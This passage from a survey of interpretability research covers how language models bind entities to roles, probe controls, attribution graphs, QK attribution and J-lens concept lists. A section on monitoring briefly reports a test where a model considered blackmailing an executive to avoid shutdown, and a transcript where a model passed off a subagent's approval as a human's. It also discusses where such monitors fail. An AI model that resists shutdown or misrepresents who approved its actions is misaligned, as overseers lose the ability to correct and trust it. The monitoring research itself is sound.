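What belongs to what can also change as a story proceeds. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that two earlier models, BART and T5, represent the state of entities as it changes through a text, and that linear probes can read this state. This suggests that the models keep a running record and update it with every sentence.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no such record in more recent models. Each text listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and then asked about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last token correctly classified whether a mentioned object was in that box almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for identifying which box contained each object were right less than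 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant facts only once the question is clear.

The experiments on DINOv2's summary token showed that a linear probe's failure is limited evidence that information is absent. How the models handled removals is better evidence that they lack a proper record.

After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model attaches a tag to the jar that makes it a less likely answer for any box. This worked in the original test because no object was in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail if Box 0 and Box 3 each contained a pill and the text removed the one from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B then wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the pill to the answer in about three quarters of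 these failures. The models represented the removal and the pill but did not properly bind them to the box.

When two boxes swap contents, models also seem to wait until they are asked about a box to work out what it contains. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the boxes then swap items. The evidence suggests that the model keeps the original links rather than updating both boxes immediately, and that when asked about Box R, it redirects the search to the item that started in Box S.

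When Oh and Demberg replaced the activation just after the swap instruction, this mainly affected the answer about the box in the original question. Replacing the activation just before the answer had a stronger effect and affected the answers for all three boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

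They also changed the tags that these heads compare. Shifting the tag in the query towards the other item redirected attention to it, and shifting the matching keys as well cancelled the change, as expected if the heads find the item by comparing tags. In two Llama models, the two shifts did not cancel out, and the keys seemed to carry most of the information. The models may share a general strategy, but a circuit found in one does not necessarily carry over to another.

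### Why a successful probe does not show use

Several of these findings rely on probes, and a probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

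| Probe and task | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, parts of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, grammatical links between words | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The two probes for parts of speech were equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer could learn almost any labels. The probe in the last row had to identify a relation, namely which word each word depends on. It was slightly more accurate when arbitrary rules determined the links, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents.

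*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that there is no reason to punish memorisation and that a more complex probe is less likely to miss what a model has learned. This is a fair point if one only wants to know whether the information is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on a control task depends partly on the activations, since it fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, presents them as a check on probes.

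A probe's control has to account for the shortcut the probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have succeeded just by registering an activation's position in the chain of reasoning. The controls therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position, so position could not explain any advantage over them. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls. A probe for roles needs a similar check, because the agent usually comes first in English. The probe should still identify the doctor as the agent in "the nurse was treated by the doctor".

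Even a probe that passes these checks only shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Tang and colleagues found that activations at the box number encoded whether an object had left that particular box, and that probes read this more accurately there than at the object's token. But erasing the information at the object's token brought the removed object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number did not. The model relied on the cruder information at the object's token even though more precise information was available at the box number.

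### What interventions add to a heatmap, and what they cost

Interventions test whether a model used a binding much more directly than heatmaps do. Exchanging two tags changes the model's answer for Alice's city from Paris to Bangkok, while every word of the input stays the same. A heatmap for the original answer might highlight "Alice" and "France", but both words would also matter to a model that linked them in some other way. Propositional probes help show who fills which role because they output the links explicitly, so the reader doesn't have to infer them from highlighted words.

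These methods need access to a model's activations. Researchers also have to write pairs of texts for which the hypotheses predict different answers, usually from templates with single-word names and objects. By contrast, anyone with a suitable program can compute a heatmap for an ordinary sentence without deciding in advance what the model might be doing.

A hypothesis can also pass its tests because the templates are too simple to reveal where it fails. Position explained the answers well in texts with two or three pairs. But in texts with 20 pairs, a model based on exact position alone predicted gemma-2-2b-it's answers worse than assigning every pair the same probability.

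## Can attribution between internal features show how a relation is used?

Researchers need a hypothesis about binding before they can test it with an intervention. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that can suggest such hypotheses. Like a heatmap, the graph it produces shows attributions for a single text, but these are attributions between features inside the model.

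A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that a second network, called a transcoder, has learned to pick out. The transcoder imitates the model's MLPs, the small networks that work on each token separately. It has millions of features, but only a few are active at any token. Many features match something people can name, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle".

The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is

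$$e_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its total input, so every feature has its own version of completeness.

This only works if the effects are linear, and attention isn't linear. A head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} M x_j$ to token $i$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix, $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The attention weights depend on the text, so Ameisen and colleagues fix each one at the value it had on the text being studied. The sum is then linear in the $x_j$, and each token contributes one term.

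They checked the graphs by switching off features in the real model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. But the graph's predictions became less accurate with each layer after the switched-off feature, so they treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to that word. The graph does not show why it attended there and not to some other word. Ameisen and colleagues found that this missing information makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many texts.

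Questions about roles are likely to be among them. Suppose a model reads "The doctor treated the nurse" and has to name the person who was treated. If it finds the answer through attention, the graph has an edge from "nurse" in the sentence to the answer "nurse". For "The nurse treated the doctor", the edge runs from "doctor" to the answer "doctor". The graph changes with the swap, but it only shows which word the model copied. The model used the relation one step earlier, to select that word.

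*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images and also holds attention fixed, so a graph for the cup and the plate would have the same gap.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with QK attribution, named after the query and the key that a head compares. They start by writing the residual stream at both tokens as a sum of features:

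$$x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j b_j f_j + r_k$$

The $f$ are feature directions, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their activations at the query token and the key token. The remainders $r_q$ and $r_k$ hold a constant term and whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Before the softmax, the attention score is $x_q^\top W x_k$, where the matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out gives

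$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(f_i^\top W f_j) + \text{terms with } r_q \text{ or } r_k$$

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query token with one at the key token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that $f_i^\top W f_j$ depends only on the model's weights. It is therefore the same for every text, and only the activations vary.

Return to the doctor and the nurse. Suppose the token where the model must answer has the features "a person comes next", with activation 1, and "asks who was treated", with activation 2. The token "nurse" has the features "person", with activation 2, and "was treated", with activation 1. With some invented weights, the table for one head is

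| Query feature | Key feature "person" (2) | Key feature "was treated" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "a person comes next" (1) | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| "asks who was treated" (2) | 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |

The middle number in each product is the weight. The attention score of "nurse" is 8. The token "doctor" is also a person but lacks the feature "was treated", so its score is 4. If these were the only two tokens, the softmax would give "nurse" 98% of the attention. Without the entry in the lower right corner, the two tokens would have the same score.

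If the sentence becomes "The nurse treated the doctor", that entry moves to "doctor". In this idealised case, the table is enough to answer all three questions about a map. It changes under the swap, shows that the model used the relation, and identifies the role.

Unlike ordinary pair scores, the scores for these pairs have a direction. A head treats queries and keys differently, so $f_i^\top W f_j$ and $f_j^\top W f_i$ can differ. For example, a head may respond strongly to "asks who was treated" at the query and "was treated" at the key, but not at all when the two are swapped. This direction shows which token attends to which but not who treated whom, because only the feature "was treated" carries the role.

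The feature labels therefore matter. If the feature were really "second person mentioned", the table would have the same numbers for both sentences. Only a passive sentence, such as "The nurse was treated by the doctor", would reveal the mistake.

### Two cases with interventions

To decide which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. They avoid this by using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features, to describe the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. However, this makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear, and those edges may hold only for the text being analyzed.

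For "Aunt Sally", the important heads matched features at the second "Aunt" with two kinds of feature at "Sally", one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had produced the second kind by copying information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". They attended from "Sally" to "Aunt" because a feature for first names matched a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

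Kamath and colleagues then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention. The model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. So the feature controlled where the heads attended, which the original graph could not have shown. They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, perhaps because later heads make up for the ones that stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

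The second case is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the original graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question. QK attribution showed that the heads match a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The researchers turned the "correct answer" feature down on option B and up on option A or C, and they report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed this mechanism.

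We can think of "correct answer" as a role and 1945 as its filler. The experiment gave the role a different filler without changing the question, much as swapping two binding IDs made the model place Alice in Bangkok. But the researchers could not fully explain how the model had given 1945 this role, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

### Heads that check whether two things match

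Another of their examples comes closer to a relation between two things. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features at "banana" feed into the judgement, but they don't explain why the answers differ. The difference is in the heads that carry the information, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not.

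According to the tables of feature pairs, this happened because the pair of yellow and banana raised the attention score in the first group and lowered it in the second, while the pair of red and banana did the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "no".

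Unlike a heatmap, the table of pairs shows that the model compared the colour with the banana, and the intervention confirms that the answer depends on this comparison. There is only one way to assign the roles, though, since a banana can't be the colour of yellow.

### What the table of pairs can miss

A large entry in the table may have no effect on where a head attends, because the softmax compares scores across tokens. In the nurse example, 4 of the nurse's 8 points made no difference, because the doctor got the same 4. To see which entries matter, one has to compare the tables for all competing tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to do this.

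Position is another gap, because many models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's place in the text. Part of the attention score therefore comes from the distance between tokens rather than from any feature. Kamath and colleagues left position aside for "Aunt Sally", where there was only one name to find. With two aunts in the text, position might affect which name the model repeats. It could matter even more for roles, because English often marks the agent by word order.

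An attention score also has many terms. If each token has 100 active features, the score is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs, plus the remainders. In a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads that found "Sue" matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary". They also independently matched two features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

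The same edge can also pass through dozens of attention components. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduced this number by retraining models to use as few links between tokens as possible. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and both predicted text almost as well as before. This made it much easier to identify the heads behind an edge. But the resulting explanation describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently. Researchers can also replace attention with simpler learned units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs built this way for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

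Finally, a graph normally contains only the features that were active on one text. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that switching off a feature usually changes which features are active in the next layer, and that the features entering or leaving account for most of the resulting change. A standard graph misses these entries and exits. The paper's version also predicts which features will enter, which removes most of the error. Swapping two roles in a sentence would probably also activate new features, so a graph of the original sentence is unlikely to predict the model's behaviour on the swapped one.

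### What one head does across many texts

An explanation that fits one text may be too narrow. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's tool for examining a head's behaviour on a wide range of texts. They used it to revisit a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which the head was most active contained such a question. Their best guess is that the head finds whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but they are not sure this covers everything it does.

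Another head attends from the second part of a year to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. The feature pairs suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested every year in that range, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Attributions for single texts had not revealed this limit.

Their most relevant example is a head that responds to a relation between places. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said that all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.17), but the head's matrices turn them into a query and keys that point in largely opposite directions (−0.47), which explains the result.

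The words alone don't always show such a relation. In a text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", so a heatmap would have highlighted a word that has nothing to do with Africa. QK attribution traced this attention to a Zambian feature that an earlier head had written at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

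The researchers varied the inputs systematically, so these tests are good evidence that the head responds to whether a city belongs to a country. But the head is also active on many ordinary texts that don't fit this description. The tool also still examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it can't show competition between tokens.

### Attributing a score to binding

Kamath and colleagues left the binding of entities for future work. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied it without learned features in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. Their texts placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked, for example, which box contained the jam. Earlier interventions had shown that models can find the answer through the object's place in the list or through its name.

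To isolate the first mechanism in a head, Lee and colleagues averaged the products of queries and keys for boxes whose place in the list matched that of the object in the question. They then subtracted the average for boxes whose place did not match. The difference is the part of the query-key space that registers a match in order. A similar subtraction isolates the name. In Llama 3.1-8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions and names nine or ten.

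They could then split any query into three parts that add up to the whole:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{name}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

Attention scores are linear in the query, so every box's score can be split in the same way. In one example, the head relied more on names than on order, and the split left a good part of the scores unexplained. It also showed small errors that the final attention weights could have hidden, such as a wrong box getting a score for the right order.

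Exchanging either the order part or the name part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and exchanging both parts moved most of it. Exchanging random directions had almost no effect. This is the most direct evidence so far that one can attribute attention to binding. However, the method requires knowing in advance what to look for, and an object can never trade roles with a box.

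### Two methods that need no trained features

Two other methods from 2026 work on the original model without a transcoder or an autoencoder. Both use a standard task called indirect object identification. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should answer "Alice".

UNPACK, introduced in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), traces credit for the answer back to the input tokens. At each head, it divides the credit among the earlier components that supplied the query, the key and the content that the head copied. Researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small solves this task, so Chen and colleagues tested whether UNPACK could recover three known connections between groups of heads. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of the traces and usually ranked among the top three.

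UNPACK gave the most credit to "Alice", or the equivalent name, in 97% of the texts when it followed all three inputs, but in only 21% when it followed the keys alone. It also gave different credit to the same word in different places. When Chen and colleagues explained the wrong answer, "Bob", the first "Bob" received 22% of the positive credit and the second received 7%. In control texts without a repeated name, the name in the second position received 24% of the credit for its own answer. This contrast fits the known mechanism, in which the repetition of "Bob" causes later heads to suppress that name. The first "Bob" also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, which range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

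Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK only on this task. UNPACK also describes what the model did on a given text, not what it would have done on a different text.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that addresses two of the gaps in QK attribution. ACC++ works with the attention weight after the softmax, so it takes competing tokens into account, and it includes the rotation that encodes position. For each head that attends strongly to a token, it splits the output of every earlier component into signals along the directions the head compares. It ranks these signals with Integrated Gradients and removes them one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs and token embeddings.

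The graphs are much smaller than those of an earlier version. For Gemma-2 2B on this task, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a test checked whether the description fitted the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. By this measure, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Removing some of the signals often affected the model's answers as well as its attention.

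### The nearest thing to a role swap

Franco and colleagues also compared two versions of the task. In one, the recipient's name comes first, as with Alice and Bob above. In the other, the giver's name comes first, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a drink to", where the answer is "Bob".

GPT-2's graphs fell into two clear groups, one for each version. In both versions, the same head copied the name to the output, but it received very different signals. When the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked that name with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the model relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Pythia-160M's graphs instead fell into groups based on sentence wording.

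So the graph can change when the giver and the recipient trade places, and the labels help explain why. But "second item in a parallel pair" describes a position in a list, not the role of recipient. The two sentences also differ in more than word order, because one has "Bob" twice and the other has "Alice" twice. A model can answer both correctly without representing who gave the drink to whom, because it can choose the name that occurs only once. The known mechanism in GPT-2 does roughly this.

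No published study appears to have applied attribution graphs, QK attribution, UNPACK or ACC++ to strictly role-swapped sentences, such as the two about the doctor and the nurse. Song and colleagues studied a true role swap inside three vision-language models, but they used interventions rather than attribution. They paired questions that differ only in which object has which role. Copying the activations at both objects' names from one question into the other often restored the first question's answer. Copying activations from the picture had no effect, as expected, because the picture comes before the question and its activations are the same in both runs.

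They also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the object being located from the object it is compared with. Disrupting this direction made the models worse at questions that depend on these roles. Strengthening it improved accuracy on photographs in most settings, even though they had estimated it from simple artificial scenes. The models therefore store this role in a form that affects their answers. QK attribution could show whether particular heads match this direction with the objects' locations, and whether the match moves to the other object when the question changes.

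## Do lists of active concepts inside a model keep track of roles?

Attribution graphs take a lot of work, since someone has to train a transcoder, compute a graph for each text and work out what its features mean. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes less work and turns the activation at any token into a short list of words. Anthropic presented it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026).

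For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the list contains "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to "6".

### How the J-lens works

The J-lens measures how a small change to the residual stream $h$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ would affect the model's final state, both at that token and at later ones. It averages this gradient over a thousand texts and then scores every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

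$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w, \qquad \text{score}(w) = v_w\cdot h$$

Here $u_w$ is the vector the model itself uses to compute the score of $w$ from its final state. Each word therefore has its own direction $v_w$ in the residual stream, and the words with the highest scores form the list.

Apart from a normalisation step, this is gradient times input again, with an activation in place of the input and a gradient averaged over texts in place of the gradient for one text. The average gradient shows what an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

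Usually only about 25 word directions are active at once. The J-space part of an activation is the part that a weighted sum of so few directions can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Replacing only the J-space part of the chosen concept with another concept's brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the much larger remainder.

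In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) modified the method because they suspected that errors build up as the gradient passes back through many layers. The R-lens computes the same average with three rules from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. The first treats the divisor in each normalisation step as constant, and the second does the same for the nonlinear factor in the activation function. The third gives each branch half the relevance where the network multiplies two branches. The R-lens leaves attention and the model's own output unchanged.

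The R-lens gives clearer lists than the J-lens in early layers. At "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. The R-lens had no such advantage in the smallest models.

The R-lens still returns a ranked list of words. In the original method, every direction corresponds to a word, so the R-lens can represent relations no better than the J-lens can. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) at one point mistakenly describes the R-lens as indexing its directions by relation.

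### The same words in different roles

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these concepts are related. Like the sum of the duck and the capybara, the list records only which concepts are present. They think it plausible that the model also organises the concepts in a way the lens can't show.

In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that a model might have one representation for a dog as agent and another for a dog as patient. The vocabulary has no word for either, so the lens could at best show "dog" for both.

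Dawlah and colleagues explain why this matters for safety, using the example "the model plans to deceive the user". Swapping "model" and "user" keeps the same concepts, but only the original sentence describes a model that someone should stop.

The lists might still reveal the roles, because the J-lens produces a separate list for every token. The list at "user" could contain "victim" for the first sentence and "liar" for the second. The position of each list would then link a person to a role, much as DINOv2's patch tokens keep an object's colour and shape together. Experiments would need to test whether this happens.

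### A test that separates roles from word order

Dawlah and colleagues ran such an experiment on three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT. Each model read 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. The sentences came in sets of four that put the same word in both roles and both positions. In one worked example, the model had to answer "Who treated someone?":

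| Sentence | Doctor's role | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 26.7% | 72.6% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 8.5% | 90.9% |

The more likely answer depends on the role, not the position. The model is less certain when the lawyer gives the treatment, perhaps because doctors usually do.

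The researchers then trained linear probes to recover the role from the activation at the end of the sentence, taken about three quarters of the way through the layers. For the J-space part, they kept up to 16 word directions and compared it with a random 16-dimensional subspace. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
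| Everything except the J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The random subspace shows that much of the drop from over 97% to under 59% comes from the subspace's small size, since keeping only a few directions out of thousands loses most of the information. The comparison between the last two rows matters more. If the lists kept track of roles, the J-space part should do better than random directions, but it did slightly worse.

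That comparison is inexact because the random directions stay the same for every sentence while the selected words change. A linear probe may also miss information that depends on combinations, as with DINOv2's summary token. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried quadratic and other nonlinear probes, but the J-space part still did no better than the random subspace.

The words were not very informative. The top ones were a mixture of meaningless fragments and grammatical terms, such as "noun" and "Passive" in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Someone who saw "Passive" could work out the roles, but only by checking the sentence to see which person came first.

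### New words and earlier questions

The high figures come from probes that were trained and tested on the same pair of words. When the researchers trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28.3% for the full residual stream and 32.0% for the J-space part.

Some loss is unavoidable there. A probe can learn to tell "the doctor treated the nurse" from "the nurse treated the doctor", but with a new pair, nothing at the end of the sentence indicates which person the label refers to. This would explain a fall to 50%, but not a result far below it. The reversal affected all the activations Dawlah and colleagues tested, so they attribute it to how they set up the probes.

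Testing at the word itself is fairer because the position identifies whose role is being tested. For new pairs, the full residual stream reached 59.4% to 64.4%, the random subspace 57.5% to 71.3%, and the J-space part 51.0% to 52.4%. The J-space part again shows no sign of roles. But the evidence for a general representation of "agent" is weak everywhere, and three pairs of words are too few for a firm conclusion.

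The order of the text also limits what the test can show. The question about who did what came after each sentence, so it could not affect how the models processed that sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues found that asking a question before a passage can change which concepts appear in the lists. "Past" never appeared when they asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a passage, but it did appear while the model read the same passage after they had asked when the events took place. The sentences about doctors and nurses therefore show only that the lists do not include roles by default. Roles might still appear if the question came first, or if the model needed them for a plan of its own.

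### Pushing and removing directions

Dawlah and colleagues also changed the activations to find out what the models use. For each person, they averaged the gradient of the difference between two answers' scores, for example "doctor" minus "nurse", and shifted the activation along the resulting direction. In Gemma-3-12B, this changed the log-odds of the answer by +0.94 one way and −0.99 the other, compared with −0.01 for a random direction.

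A push that changed the roles should have narrowed the gap between the answers to "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor". With the strongest push on Gemma-3-27B-IT, the gap grew by 0.18, compared with 0.22 in a control that used the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a farmer. In the other two models, the push also had no more effect than the control.

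This direction was unlikely to change roles because it is close to the difference between the J-lens directions for "doctor" and "nurse", and averaging over sentences with both roles cancels much of what distinguishes the roles. Pushing along it should mostly make the model more likely to say "doctor", regardless of who treated whom. A second method contrasted the two roles, but at the end of the sentence its directions were unstable and pushing along them did not change the answers.

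Dawlah and colleagues' check on their editing method also failed. They swapped the J-lens components of two words, the same kind of edit that had turned the spider into an ant. The probability of the other word changed by no more than 0.005 in any of the three models, well below their minimum of 0.05. One likely reason is that they edited only one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues often swapped components at every token across a range of layers. Dawlah and colleagues accept that their edits may have been too weak to affect binding, so the steering results provide little evidence about whether the models use the J-space to assign roles.

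Removing directions had a clearer effect. The researchers erased the ten most active word directions at the token for one of the people, then asked either who filled a role or which person matched a professional description. The last two columns show the share of its margin between the two answers that the model lost on role questions, minus the share it lost on description questions, in percentage points.

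| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Extra loss on role questions | Extra loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 27.3 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.5 | 0.6 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the damage was specific to role questions and recurred with the R-lens and a second version of the J-lens. Erasing directions at the end of the sentence had no effect. Dawlah and colleagues count only this model as showing damage to binding. They treat the similar drop in Gemma-3-12B as inconclusive because the two kinds of question were not equally easy for that model before the erasure. Gemma-3-27B-IT is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and the only instruction-tuned model of the three, so the experiment can't show whether size or instruction tuning matters.

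Removing the J-space part damages binding even though probes find no roles in it, possibly because the model uses other information in that part to work out roles. If one of the erased directions represented "Passive", for instance, the model might no longer identify the person mentioned first as the one treated. That would impair its answers to role questions without affecting the professional descriptions. The experiment did not test this explanation.

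### What a monitor can learn from a list

The lists have already revealed things that a model's output did not. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, "leverage" and "threat" were on Sonnet 4.5's list before it had written a word. But "threat" could mean either the danger to the model or what the model might do to the executive, and readers can tell which is more likely only from the surrounding emails.

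Two other transcripts from Gurnee and colleagues resemble the pair of sentences about deception. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received made-up search results. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 had a subagent approve an action and then presented the approval as a human's. The list contained "fake" and "fraud" in both cases, although the model was the target of the deception in the first and the deceiver in the second.

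The first list came from inside the search results and the second from the model's own message, so a word's location offers some clue to roles. The clue is unreliable because chat training also puts the assistant's reactions into the lists at the user's tokens. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, "dangerous" appeared before the user's sentence ended. A word like "deceive" at a user's token could therefore be about the user's plan or the model's response to it.

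Anyone who monitors a model this way should read the transcript when an alarming word appears, because the word alone doesn't show who is doing what. An automatic filter that counts such words would flag a model that detects fraud just as it would flag one that commits it. Neel Nanda, who also contributed to the commentary, expects the J-lens to be more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. A list without alarming words doesn't prove that the model is safe either. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space altogether.

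Other methods can express relations. Some systems describe an activation in whole sentences, but Gurnee and colleagues note that they take more compute and may invent details. A probe could instead read roles from the rest of the residual stream, where Dawlah and colleagues decoded them almost perfectly for familiar words. To be useful as a monitor, the probe would have to work for people and actions absent from its training data, but the linear probes in this experiment were right less than two thirds of the time on new pairs.

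## How much of a language model's multi-step reasoning do token scores explain?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes some of their work visible but makes attribution harder. A model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. A score for a number in the prompt usually measures the number's direct influence on the answer, but the number may have influenced the answer through a step written several sentences earlier.

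Suppose a prompt says that a cupboard holds 3 cups, 4 plates, 5 bowls and 2 jugs, and asks for the total. The model writes:

1. 3 + 4 = 7
2. 7 + 5 = 12
3. 12 + 2 = 14

In the last line, the model can get 14 from the 12 and the 2 alone, so a method that correctly splits the credit for "14" gives each of them 1/2. Of the four numbers in the prompt, only the 2 then gets any credit, although changing any of them would change the answer.

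### Passing scores back through the steps

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) recover these indirect influences with a method called CAGE. It builds a graph whose nodes are tokens or whole sentences, rather than learned features as in Anthropic's attribution graphs.

CAGE uses an ordinary attribution method to score each generated piece of text against everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each generated piece add up to 1. The results form a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of the credit for piece $i$ that goes to the earlier piece $j$. To get the total influence $Y$, CAGE multiplies the shares along every route through the text and adds up the routes:

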